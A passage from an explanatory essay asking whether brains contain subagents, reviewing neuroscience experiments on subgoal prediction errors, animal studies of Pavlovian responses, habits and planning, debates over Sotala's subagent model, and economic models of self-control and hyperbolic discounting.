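| Mirror image of the old position | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Same distance from the truck, shorter total | 4 | 3 | +0.13 | 0 |

The figures leave out the small discount for the time the jump takes. The mirror-image jump is the control. The package visibly moves and the player has to change direction, but neither distance changes, so any response to the movement itself should appear there too.

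### What the recordings picked up

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues first used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp. Nine people each played for an hour, making 190 deliveries on average, and were paid ten cents per delivery. The package jumped farther away on a third of the trials, jumped to the mirror-image position on another third, and stayed put on the rest. Bad news about ordinary rewards typically produces a negative shift in voltage along the middle of the scalp. The farther jumps produced a similar shift compared with the mirror-image jumps, measured 200 to 600 milliseconds after the jump (p < 0.01). The shift peaked later than the usual response to bad news, but its timing fits earlier studies with similarly complicated feedback.

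Thirty other people then played the game during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The jumps that moved the package farther away now varied in size, so the analysis could look for regions that responded more to bigger setbacks. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the anterior insula on both sides showed this pattern. The effects were small. If the analysis measured distance in pixels, as the rest of the paper does, a package that landed 100 pixels farther away raised the signal by roughly 0.03 to 0.12 per cent. The correlation remained when the analysis controlled for how far the package had moved across the screen.

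The team also examined some small regions previously linked to prediction errors. The habenula and the right amygdala were more active after farther jumps than after mirror-image ones (p < 0.05 for each), but the left amygdala was not. In a second scanning study with 14 people, the package sometimes jumped nearer. Activity in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to good news about rewards, rose with the size of the predicted error (p < 0.05), but activity in the left did not. These results are weaker evidence than the cingulate result, because a few tests at that threshold can easily produce a positive result by chance.

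Two findings suggest that these results aren't just due to jumps attracting attention. Shifts of attention usually make the voltage at the middle of the scalp more positive, but the effect here was negative. In the scanner, the areas normally involved in shifting attention responded to jumps in general but not to the change in distance to the package. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out attention entirely.

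### Do people prefer the nearer package?

The argument so far depends on players caring about the package only as a step towards delivery. If picking it up gave them ordinary reward, a flat learner would also produce an error when the package jumped, and the recordings would not be evidence of pseudo-reward.

Another experiment in the same paper tested this. At the start of each trial, 22 new participants chose between two packages, with no jumps. One package might be close to the truck but far from the house. Someone who found the pickup itself rewarding should favour the package nearer the truck when the two trips were about the same length, since that reward would come sooner.

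Across 100 trials per participant, the length of the whole trip strongly affected choices (average regression coefficient −7.6, p < 0.001), while the distance to the package had no detectable effect (−0.16, p = 0.43). Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that someone who is otherwise indifferent would choose a trip 20 per cent longer than the alternative only about 18 per cent of the time. If the trips were equally long but one package was twice as far from the truck, she would choose the farther package about 46 per cent of the time. The distance to the package also had no appreciable effect when the analysis included only trips of similar length.

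The team then fitted two models to each person's choices, one with an ordinary reward for reaching the package and one without. The choices favoured the model without that reward by an average factor of 4.31, which is moderate evidence. A hierarchical learner can explain both the choices and the recordings. A flat learner that cares only about delivery can explain only the choices, and adding an ordinary reward for the package lets it explain the recordings but no longer the choices. This argument combines results from different people, and none of those in the scanner made the choices.

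The brain can therefore have a separate signal for a subgoal without making a choice that goes against the final goal. In the two-door maze the worker chose the door, but in the delivery game the upper level can choose the package by the length of the whole trip, and pseudo-reward only has to guide the truck to it. A straight line to the chosen package is the best route for both the subgoal and the whole trip.

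### Good news and bad news raise the same signal

*Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, by Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, followed up on this work eight years later. In its first experiment, 30 people played while the package sometimes jumped to within 120 pixels of the truck, with the total distance unchanged. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, rose by about 0.14 per cent compared with mirror-image jumps. But in the 2011 study, activity there had risen when the package moved farther away. The region seems to respond to how surprising the package's move is, whether the move is good or bad.

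This counts against the idea that the signal acts as a reward. If a maze worker's score rose by the same amount whether its door moved nearer or farther away, the worker would never learn to reach it. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the signal instead controls how much the brain learns from an event, so that it learns more from surprising ones. Even so, the brain can be surprised by the distance to the package only if it had an expectation about that distance, separate from its expectation about the whole trip.

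They also mention that the region might be tracking the distance from the package to the house, which the design can't rule out. When the total distance is fixed, moving the package one step closer to the truck puts it one step farther from the house. Either way, the brain would be tracking one part of the trip separately.

The nucleus accumbens was a better candidate for a signal that distinguishes good news from bad, but the response found in 14 people in 2011 didn't reappear in these 30.

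In the follow-up's second experiment, each jump changed both the distance to the package and the length of the whole trip. The researchers chose the positions so that the two changes were only weakly related, and analysed scans from 40 people. They expected the medial prefrontal cortex to respond to both. It responded to errors about the whole trip, but they found no response to errors about the package, even with a lenient statistical threshold. They suggest that the experiment may have lacked the power to separate the effects, since the two kinds of error still had a correlation of 0.31, or that people may attend to the package only when they learn nothing new about the whole trip. This experiment also deducted points for every unnecessary detour, which may have made players think more about the whole trip.

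If attention explains the medial prefrontal signal, this part of the brain looks less like a worker with a fixed job, such as the one in the maze that reacts to its own door whatever happens elsewhere in the building. The signal may instead come from a single system that attends to one level of the task at a time.

A 2013 experiment by Carlos Diuk and others gives better evidence for two standards operating at once. Its task had two levels, and errors about each level occurred at the same moment but were statistically unrelated. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, responded separately to each error. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues think the results differ because Diuk's participants saw a separate stimulus for each level, while the truck drivers had to work out both distances from a single jump. So people can apparently follow the goal and the subgoal at once if the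 information about each is presented separately.

Reviewers have generally read these studies as support for the hierarchical account. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* cites the 2011 and 2013 experiments as support for prediction errors at both levels. Mas-Herrero (2019), who studied the two kinds of error running in parallel, cites both experiments as finding them in the ventral striatum but lists the follow-up as an exception.

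Two simultaneous errors also create a puzzle about dopamine, which many studies describe as broadcasting one error to the whole brain. If the same broadcast carried errors about both the package and the delivery, the regions receiving it would need some way to tell them apart. Otherwise, a setback on the way to the package could lower the brain's estimate of the whole delivery's value, even though the trip was no longer than before.

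### Keeping a subgoal in mind

An error signal lasts about a second, but a part with its own goal has to keep that goal for as long as it is working. *The representation and valuation of subgoals in the human brain*, a recent preprint by Grossman and others, looks at this longer period. People had to reach a series of subgoals in the right order while an fMRI scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers could tell from patterns of activity in the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex which subgoal a person was pursuing, and this information persisted over time. Several frontal regions also carried signals that matched the values in a model that plans ahead using both the current subgoal and a map of the task. The brain maps that accompany the preprint come from 29 participants.

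*When breaking down helps you move forward*, Liang and Klein-Flügge's (2026) preview of the group's paper in the journal *Neuron*, describes these findings as candidate computations for hierarchical planning. "Candidate" seems right, because being able to read the current subgoal from the insula doesn't show that the insula pursues it. The values in Grossman's model also come from knowledge of the whole task, so they could belong to a single planner that keeps track of its place in a list of subgoals.

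### Who steers the truck?

The experiments support the first condition for a subagent, a separate standard of success, at least in the sense that the brain measures progress towards a subgoal separately. The game also required players to vary their means, because the truck turned to a random angle after every move and the joystick worked relative to the truck. A movement that had just brought the truck closer might now send it the wrong way. But the whole person made these adjustments, using her eyes, her hand and her understanding of the game. None of the recordings shows that the region with the subgoal signal chose the movements, or that it would have found others if the usual ones had failed.

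They also don't show that any part sticks to a subgoal at the expense of the whole. Players chose between two packages at the start of the trial, before they were pursuing either. A harder test would offer a second package on the way. Suppose the truck is 2 steps from its package, with 9 more steps to the house, and another package appears that is 4 steps from the truck and 5 from the house. Switching would cut the remaining trip from 11 steps to 9. A part that still earned pseudo-reward for the old package would resist the switch, while a player who judged by the whole trip would switch as soon as she noticed the new package.

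People do sometimes persist in this way. Holton (2024), in *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*, found that people often complete a chosen goal at the expense of better alternatives, and that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces this tendency. Holton proposes that attention favours the current goal, which would make better alternatives easier to overlook. Aenugu (2026), in *Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior*, scanned 29 people who could switch freely between goals and subgoals, and explains their persistence by "momentum", which combines progress so far with the rate of progress. Aenugu also reports that separate brain systems support goals and subgoals. But an agent without subagents could also overlook an alternative or give too much weight to momentum. Showing that a subagent was pursuing its own goal against the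 whole agent's would require evidence that the person had already judged the second package to be better when the truck carried on towards the first.

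## Inborn responses, habits and plans in one brain

The players in the delivery game lost nothing by tracking the package. Experimenters can, however, put an animal in a setup where a response that normally brings food drives the food away. If the animal keeps making that response while it goes hungry, some part of it is probably guided by something other than getting food.

Psychologists distinguish three ways in which a brain controls behaviour. A Pavlovian response is an inborn reaction, such as approaching or freezing, to anything the animal has learned signals food or danger. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the action has been rewarded there before. When an animal plans, it chooses an action by predicting the outcome and judging how much it wants that outcome now. A dog that hears someone open the biscuit tin may run towards the sound as a Pavlovian response and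 sit down by the tin out of habit. If it finds the kitchen door shut and goes round through the garden, it is probably planning.

Natural selection shaped inborn (Pavlovian) responses, habits and plans by their effect on reproductive success, but none of them measures it. Pavlovian responses depend on how strongly something signals food or danger, habits on past rewards, and plans on the outcomes the animal expects and wants. These proxies usually favour the same action, because in most places walking towards food brings it closer and actions that were rewarded before are rewarded again.

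The firm's owners chose the sales department's commission, but natural selection, rather than the animal itself, set the standards for the parts of its brain. Because selection has no preferences, the divergence to look for in an animal is between what one controller does and what would serve the animal's own ends, such as getting a meal.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. As a chick walked, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could catch it by walking farther than usual. For the other 20 it moved twice as far as they did, so each step towards the cup put it one step farther away, and they could reach it only by walking away from it. From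 the nearest starting point, 7.6 cm from the cup, these chicks had to walk 7.6 cm away from it, while the others had to walk 15.2 cm towards it.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each trial. For half of each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it.

| Trials on which the chick reached the food | Cup moved half as far | Cup moved twice as far |
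|---|---|---|
| Only the cup moved | 99% | 35% |
| Everything visible moved | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched the motor off, every group reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials. The chicks that had failed were therefore hungry enough and could walk well enough to reach it.

Hershberger argues that a chick steers by what it sees. It walks to bring its view of the cup closer to the view it wants. The motor had reversed the effect of walking, so each correction made the error larger, as with the thermostat and the rewired boiler. Later researchers have usually treated the chicks as a case of Pavlovian approach overriding learned behaviour, though Hershberger did not. The tendency to approach was probably inborn, since the chicks had spent their short lives in small cages that were dark for most of each hour, but they had also learned to eat from this particular cup.

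Some chicks did better for a while, but then their results got worse. When only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. Later they began to turn too early, and they chased the cup as soon as they faced it. Some started walking away while pecking at the wall, then turning to lunge at the cup.

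One chick in the harder condition, No. 3, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It shuffled sideways with its head up, watching a piece of tape fixed above the cup, and lowered its head only when the tape was straight in front of it. If it looked down at the wrong moment, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did. Hershberger compares it to a typist whose keys are mislabeled, who types perfectly well unless she reads the labels.

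The approach response keeps the same target even when this leaves the chick hungry, so it meets two of the three conditions for a subagent. It hardly meets the remaining condition, varying its means, because it only moves the chick towards the cup. The lunges and sidestepping are more inventive, but they probably came from the rest of the chick as it tried to cope with the response.

### Pecks that cost pigeons their grain

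Pigeons will peck at a light that signals food even if pecking doesn't help them get it. As *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) recounts, Brown and Jenkins lit a disc on the wall, called a key, shortly before delivering grain. The grain came whatever the birds did, yet 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them starting between trials 20 and 40.

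In 1969, David and Harriet Williams changed the rule so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that most of the birds went on pecking, though less than before, and lost a significant share of their grain. Others learned to hold back, and one still collected over 90 per cent of its grain.

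Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether pigeons peck a key that cancels their grain because they haven't noticed that pecking has this effect. They gave each pigeon two kinds of trial. Pecking a red key cancelled the grain, while pecking a white key had no effect, and the experimenters matched how often grain followed each colour. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference but still pecked the red key.

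A second experiment suggests that two controllers were producing the same movement. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, timed the pecks and found that rewards changed the frequency of long pecks but not of short ones. They propose that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding, and that long pecks depend on their consequences.

A later experiment by Federico Sanabria and others found much less persistent pecking, which casts some doubt on the original result. Their key stayed lit for a fixed time, whether or not the bird pecked it. Lesaint and colleagues think that the main difference was in the pigeons, and they reproduced both results with a simulation in which two systems score each action:

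$$P(a) = (1-\omega)\,A(a) + \omega\,V(a).$$

Here $A$ is a planner's estimate of how much worse the action is than the best one available, $V$ is the learned pull of the thing the action is directed at, and $\omega$ is the weight of that pull. Suppose $A$ is −1 for pecking, because pecking loses the grain, and $V$ is 0.8 for the light. Holding back scores 0, because it is the best action by the planner's estimate and isn't directed at anything. For a pigeon with a weight of 0.9, pecking scores 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62, so the pigeon usually pecks. With a weight of 0.2, pecking scores −0.64, so the pigeon usually holds back.

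The equation also accounts for a result from Williams and Williams. When they lit a second key that was harmless to peck, pigeons that couldn't stop pecking moved their pecks to it. If both keys have the same pull, the harmless one scores 0.72 for the first pigeon and the harmful one still scores 0.62. The Pavlovian system keeps the bird pecking, and the planner shifts its choice towards the harmless key.

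Lesaint and colleagues, however, tuned the model by hand and aimed only to match the general pattern. Giving each group of pigeons a different weight in the model can reproduce a difference between two experiments even if the weights don't reflect its cause. Pavlovian responses can also weaken with experience. In *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation* (2023), rats pressed a lever that signalled food, but they pressed it less from session to session once pressing meant they didn't get the food.

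### Working for food that nobody wants

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell planning from habit in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, and the rats came to dislike that food. When they returned to the lever, rats that disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that disliked the free ones.

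No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned from it that pressing now produced something nasty. They must have combined two facts, that the lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are no longer worth having. This is a modest form of planning that habit alone can't produce.

Adams next varied the amount of practice. After 100 rewarded presses, rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than rats that still liked them, but after 500 they pressed about as much. In 2003, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau showed that damage to one part of the frontal cortex makes a rat act out of habit even after little training, while damage to a neighbouring part keeps the rat sensitive to the value of the food even after extensive training. An experimenter can therefore disable either controller and leave the other working.

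Practice isn't the only thing that affects whether habits form. Kaj Sotala, whose essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* is discussed below, quotes a 2010 review by Peter Redgrave and others that adds predictability, stress and how the reward depends on the action. If every tenth press brings food, pressing twice as fast brings twice as much, and the animal keeps learning how its presses affect the reward. If food comes with the first press after a minute, pressing faster brings almost no extra food, and habits form more easily.

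Researchers have found the same effect surprisingly hard to produce in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and others reported that after three days of pressing keys for snacks, people kept working for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day's training cut back. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and others published five experiments, including an attempt to repeat that result. Extra training did not make people less sensitive to the value of what they were working for in any of the five.

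Habits may be harder to detect in people because they need far more practice than a laboratory can offer, or because people form them quickly but override them when paying attention. A 2019 experiment by Robert Hardwick and others supports the second explanation. People practised pressing a particular key for each symbol until it was automatic, and then some of the pairings changed. They pressed the new key when they had enough time, but often pressed the old one when they had to answer very fast. The evidence for a separate habit controller is good in rats but patchier in people, whose habits may show only when they have to respond quickly.

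A simple habit is also a poor candidate for a subagent. It can persist even when it harms the animal, but nothing in it checks whether the action succeeded. The well-practised rat is like the maze worker that keeps walking into the bricks because its table of moves no longer changes.

### When habit picks the goal

Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris argued in 2015 that people can choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Someone who goes to the same supermarket every Saturday may set out without considering any other shop, but still work out a route around the roadworks.

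In the experiment, people pressed buttons that usually led to a blue screen or a red one, with more than one button for each colour. Occasionally a button led to a green screen, which was equally likely whichever button they pressed. Suppose someone presses a "blue" button, lands on green and wins points there. On the next trial, she chooses between a different "blue" button and a "red" one.

A planner should have no new reason to prefer either button, because both are equally likely to lead to green. An ordinary habit would make her press the same button again, but that button isn't on offer. If the reward has instead strengthened the habit of aiming for blue, she should choose the other blue button. People tended to choose it, and to avoid blue after a bad result on the green screen.

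This is closer to a subagent. The person learned the goal of reaching blue from past reward, and she may keep it when she has no reason to prefer blue. She uses her knowledge of where the buttons lead to reach it, so she can find another way when the old one is missing. In Cushman and Morris's account, one part selects the goal and another finds the means, though the second may be the same planner she uses for everything else.

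### How one body settles on one action

A blackbird can't eat and flee at the same time, so its brain needs a way to choose between them. In 1999, Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, make this choice in all vertebrates. Systems for feeding, escape and other actions each send the basal ganglia a signal, which is stronger when the action is more urgent. The output of the basal ganglia normally suppresses all the actions, and the strongest signal lifts the suppression of its own action.

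Part of the argument for a central arbitrator is that it needs fewer connections. If 20 systems had to suppress one another directly, each would need a connection to the 19 others, or 380 in all. With an arbitrator, each system needs one connection in and one out, or 40 in all. Adding another system takes 40 more connections without the arbitrator and only 2 with it.

Sotala, following later papers by Redgrave and others, calls the signals "bids". While the blackbird is eating, the feeding system's winning bid dampens the bid for escape, so the bird doesn't dither between the two. When a cat appears, the bid for escape becomes strong enough to win, and it then dampens the bid for feeding. Sotala notes that neuroscientists still only partly understand how the brain settles such conflicts.

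The word "bid" makes the systems sound more like agents than the proposal requires. The basal ganglia need only a signal of some strength from each system, and a reflex with no goal could supply one. A single agent that compared the values of several actions might also use this wiring. The proposal explains how a brain with several controllers could act coherently, but it leaves open whether any of them is a subagent.

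### Several subagents or one agent with many goals

Sotala treats the human mind as a collection of subagents with different goals, none clearly in charge. One of them, the default planner, looks for the best thing to do. Others, which Sotala calls protectors, learned to keep the person out of situations that once went badly, and they can overrule the planner. The idea comes from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy.

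In Sotala's example, Eric learns as a child that disagreeing with people is unsafe, so a protector makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he has no time for himself. A second protector then keeps him away from people who might ask for favours, and when this isn't enough, a third makes him too exhausted to do what he promised. The planner may see that saying no would be simpler, but it can't override the first protector. On this account, Eric's behaviour makes sense only as a series of separate solutions, each added to deal with the problems the last one caused.

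This explains why people drop some bad routines as soon as somebody points them out and keep others for years. If you show someone a quicker order for her chores, she adopts it because no subsystem opposes it. If she wants to stop looking at her phone whenever she is bored, she has to outbid a habit that has been rewarded hundreds of times. Sotala concludes that in such cases the person doesn't really know that the change would be good, because only some of her subsystems judge it so and the system as a whole favours carrying on.

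But if the overall judgement is whatever wins, a person can never act against it, and no part's goal can diverge from the whole's. Sotala's account needs another way to define what the whole person wants, such as by what she would choose if she had time to think it over.

Jan Kulveit, who studies systems made of both people and AIs, reaches a similar view in a different way. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a conversation with Daniel Filan, he says he finds it useful to take Dennett's intentional stance towards parts of his own mind. One part wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, another likes good tea, and another wants time with his partner. One part can settle a conflict by suppressing the others, but he hopes that each of his parts gets more of what it wants by belonging to him.

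Kulveit also suggests how evolution might have produced a mind like this. Simple animals needed control systems for temperature, food and mating long before they had large brains. When a general-purpose predictor developed later, evolution could connect it to the old systems without encoding every useful goal again. A person inherits a fixed target for body temperature, learns that it gets cold outside, and so takes a sweater when she goes out. An old, fixed target can therefore direct very flexible behaviour, which the chick's approach response could not do. Kulveit presents this as a guess and acknowledges that many neuroscientists dispute the underlying theory that the brain uses the same machinery to predict and to act.

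Gordon Worley, who has written about theories of the psyche, prefers to think of a person as one process with inconsistent preferences, which sometimes work together and sometimes conflict. A "subagent" is then like an actor's mask, which a person puts on to express a few preferences that the others usually drown out. Worley accepts that many people find it useful to think in terms of subagents, and that doing so can predict behaviour correctly. But he thinks subagents add parts that the explanation doesn't need, much as early astronomers could predict the planets' movements by adding more circles to their orbits.

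The best evidence for this view is that the supposed parts share so much knowledge, as Minsky's sub-personalities do. Eric's three protectors would all recognise his friends and know what counts as a good excuse, as we would expect if they were one mind that had learned to avoid three things.

Seth Herd, who worked in computational neuroscience for many years, argues that working out a strategy requires a large, closely connected set of higher brain areas, which can work on only one strategy at a time. Goals compete in parallel for the use of these areas, but only through simple associations with reward, so no goal can plot against another. When people do trick themselves, he thinks the whole person did the plotting while one goal was in control. He calls the evidence indirect but consistent.

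Someone who is saving money but wants pizza may feel tempted to order it quickly, before she notices the price. This looks like one part of her hiding information from another. Herd could reply that no part of her needs to plan this, because ordering quickly has brought her pizza without guilt in the past, so the thought of doing it again feels good.

The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Sotala allows that the parts may be passive sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time, and Herd accepts that many goals compete at once, some of them not subordinate to any other. They still disagree about whether a part can find new ways to reach its goal while the rest of the person is busy with something else.

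### Observations that would separate them

Suppose the pizza shop redesigns its website so that the price fills the screen before the order button appears, and the customer can no longer avoid seeing it by ordering quickly. An experimenter could give her a demanding task, such as adding up long columns of figures, and see whether she finds a new way to avoid the price while doing it, for instance by asking a friend to order. If she does so without interrupting the sums and can't recall making a plan, that would be strong evidence against Herd's view. If she stops adding while she thinks of it, or just returns to old routines, the idea of independently planning parts loses most of its support.

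The closest evidence favours Herd. In 2013, Ross Otto and others had people make a series of choices, some of them while also keeping track of numbers. With this extra load, people relied less on planning and more on which choices had recently been rewarded. Planning therefore seems to draw on a limited resource that other tasks also use. The experiment didn't make two plans compete, so it can't rule out a small planner with its own resources.

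A commenter on *akrasia as a collective action problem* suggests another test. If the parts were like individuals, punishing someone for oversleeping should work well, because most of the punishment would fall on the part responsible. But punishment should also work on a single agent that learns from its mistakes, so it would be more informative to look at how the behaviour changes. A habit gets weaker when punished, while a subagent should look for a way to avoid the punishment, such as turning off the alarm that records when the person got up.

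Brain damage is less helpful here than it was in the rats. It can show that habits and plans depend on different tissue, but a single agent with many goals could also use different tissue for each of its methods. A better test for the people in Cushman and Morris's experiment would be to tell them that every button is equally likely to lead to green. A single agent that had only misjudged the odds should then stop favouring blue. If people still favoured blue, and still worked out which of the new buttons led to it, their habit would be supplying a goal that went against their own judgement, and their planner would be pursuing it.

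## Impatience and self-control: economic models of a divided brain

A person can also defeat her own plans without any help from habit, because a reward looks different as it gets closer. Suppose someone values money by this formula:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{amount}}{1 + 0.5 \times \text{days of delay}}.$$

Suppose a person is offered 60 dollars now or 100 in three days. She takes the 60, because 100 in three days is worth only 40 to her now. If the choice is instead between 60 dollars in ten days and 100 in thirteen, she prefers the 100, because it is worth 13.3 dollars to her now and the 60 is worth only 10. The sums and the three-day wait between them are the same in both choices. If she chooses the 100 and can still change her mind, she will switch to the 60 about two and a half days before that payment is due.

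Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. Value falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the first day of delay removes a third of the value for her, and the eleventh removes only 8 per cent of the remaining value. An exponential discounter, who takes off the same percentage for every day, never switches. At 10 per cent a day, the 100 is worth 72.9 when the 60 is available now, and 25.4 when the 60 is ten days away and worth 20.9. Economists often use a simpler curve that approximates the hyperbola. It reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate by a fixed proportion, set by a number called β, and then discounts exponentially at a rate set by a second number, δ.

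A rate of 0.5 per day is much higher than most people's, but it makes the reversal easy to see. The dispute is about whether the woman who planned to wait and the woman who takes the 60 are two agents or one.

### A planner and a series of doers

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978), a working paper whose journal version is Thaler and Shefrin (1981), gives the best-known answer with more than one agent. Shefrin (2025) calls it the first formal economic model of individual choice with two systems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, describes the self-control problem as one that stops people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work those plans out.

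The model divides a person into one planner and a separate doer for each period. Today's doer controls today's spending and cares only about today's pleasure. The planner cares about the pleasure of all the doers but can't spend anything. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it at once.

The planner has two ways to prevent this. It can impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, that limits what the doer can do. Or it can leave the doer free to choose but make spending less attractive, for example through guilt. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt works only by reducing the doer's pleasure, which is a significant drawback.

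Suppose a person has 300 dollars to spend over three days. Each day's doer gets pleasure equal to the square root of what it spends, and the planner wants the largest total over the three days. Guilt takes away a fixed amount of pleasure for each dollar spent. To make a doer choose to stop at a given sum, the planner has to impose enough guilt to destroy half the pleasure that sum would have brought.

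| | Spending on days 1, 2 and 3 | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 300, 0, 0 | 17.3 |
| Best use of guilt | 50, 50, 200 | 21.2 |
| A rule of 100 dollars a day | 100, 100, 100 | 30.0 |

Nobody comes after the last doer, so it needs no guilt, and the planner therefore leaves it most of the money. The rule does best here because the example assumes that it is free to enforce and that nothing unexpected happens. If a pipe burst on day 2, the rule would stop her from paying the plumber.

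Firms face the same choice between rules and incentives. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a bank whose owner approves loans partly by a scoring formula and partly by interviewing applicants. If he hires an equally skilled loan officer, he may drop the interviews and rely on the formula, because the officer doesn't keep the profits and may get careless. They argue that people also use rules to control their own doers. Christmas clubs, which locked up savers' money until December, were popular even though they paid no interest for many years. Some people borrowed against their own savings accounts at a higher rate than the accounts paid, apparently because they had a rule against touching their savings.

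In the standard theory a consumer can never gain by having fewer options, so these saving habits need explaining. But the habits are a weak test of the model, because Shefrin and Thaler built it with such behaviour in mind. They also claim only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences. The model assumes that the doers are short-sighted and doesn't explain how they became so.

### Work as the price of a treat

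*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, 2008) also divides the brain into a far-sighted system and a short-sighted one, but in its model the far-sighted system lacks information. The two systems can differ in what they know, how far ahead they look, and how strongly they want things relative to what those things are worth. The model's results depend on which of these conflicts are present.

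The following example illustrates the first two. Suppose an evening out is worth 10 on a good night and 4 on an ordinary night, the two are equally common, and going out always leads to a loss of 6 later. The upper system prefers going out on good nights, for a net gain of 4, and staying in on ordinary nights, when going out would mean a net loss of 2. But only the lower system can tell which kind of night it is, and because it ignores later losses, it pushes for going out every time. The upper system gains an average of 1 per night if it permits every evening out, and nothing if it forbids them all.

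Now suppose the upper system permits an evening out only after an extra hour of work, which feels like a loss of 5 at the time and earns money worth 5 later. The lower system accepts on a good night, because 10 − 5 is positive, and declines on an ordinary night, because 4 − 5 is negative. For the upper system, the later money offsets the loss, so its average gain rises to 2 per night, as much as if it had known which nights were good.

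The hour of work separates good nights from ordinary ones because the lower system feels the effort immediately, though it ignores the money. The rule is needed only when both conflicts are present. If the upper system knew which nights were good, it could give orders, and if the lower system were far-sighted, it would stay in on ordinary nights without the work requirement. Their 2006 working paper sums up the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today".

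Brocas and Carrillo find that the upper system sets a cap in the other case, where the lower system knows more and wants too much. Suppose the right number of drinks is one at a quiet dinner, two at a birthday and three at a wedding, and the lower system always wants one more than that. The upper system could subtract one from every request, but the lower system would then get what it wanted by asking for one more than it wanted. A limit of three drinks is harder to evade. It reduces the number at the wedding from four to the right number, three, and leaves the other occasions unchanged.

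A cap can be useful even without excess desire. In Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo's *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, a coordinator divides limited resources between systems working on different tasks, and each system knows its own needs better than the coordinator does. The best arrangement again caps what a system can take.

These results describe what an ideal designer would do, and a brain need not contain one. They also assume that the lower system responds to the terms it is offered. It could learn from reward alone that stronger urges get more, without knowing that it was misleading anybody, so this response need not involve the plotting that Herd doubts simple goals can produce.

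### Interests with no manager above them

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks no such designer is needed. His *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005) contrasts his account with conventional theories in which a governing faculty, such as the ego, judges future choices consistently. He derives the conflict from the hyperbolic curve.

On Ainslie's account, rewards create interests. An interest is roughly the set of wishes and tactics that a particular reward sustains, and it survives because that reward is the most attractive one at some time. A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the writer John Cheever as its example. In the morning, someone like Cheever plans a productive evening, but in the afternoon he prefers to drink. Both interests survive because each wins at its own time of day. The morning interest can get its way only by doing something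 about the afternoon in advance.

It can, for example, make each choice stand for many. Suppose the woman from the first example faces her choice every week, with 60 dollars available at once or 100 three days later. If she considers only this week, the 60 is worth 60 to her now and the 100 is worth 40, so she takes the 60. But if she expects to go on choosing as she does today, she compares thirteen weeks of taking the smaller sum with thirteen weeks of waiting, and waiting is worth slightly more, at 107.5 against 106.9. The twelve later choices are far enough away that she prefers the 100 in each, and together they just outweigh her preference for the 60 today. An exponential discounter would gain nothing from grouping her choices this way, because she would already prefer the same option in all thirteen.

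Nobody enforces the bargain, so it holds only while she believes that giving in today would make her give in later. A plausible excuse ("it's my birthday") can therefore end it. Shefrin and Thaler, who discuss Ainslie's idea as a private bet with oneself, give the example of a rule against ever eating doughnuts. One doughnut hardly affects anyone's weight, but breaking the rule once may end it and lead to a lifetime of eating doughnuts.

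Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, argues that this process needs neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. He accepts that, as a result, incentives alone no longer predict what a person will do. Two people with the same discount curve and the same temptations may behave differently because only one of them trusts herself.

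Brocas and Carrillo assume the conflict and derive from it impatience that declines with delay, whereas Ainslie starts with that kind of impatience and derives the conflict. His order is more interesting for the general claim about subagents, because he starts with a single way of valuing rewards and still ends up with wishes that work against each other. A model that starts with a planner and doers can't show that one set of preferences would divide.

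But his interests are odd candidates for subagents. In the afternoon, the drinker uses all of Cheever's memory and cunning to find the bottle, which is more like a new chief executive taking over a firm than like a sales department pursuing its own goals within it.

### Could it be one agent whose tastes change?

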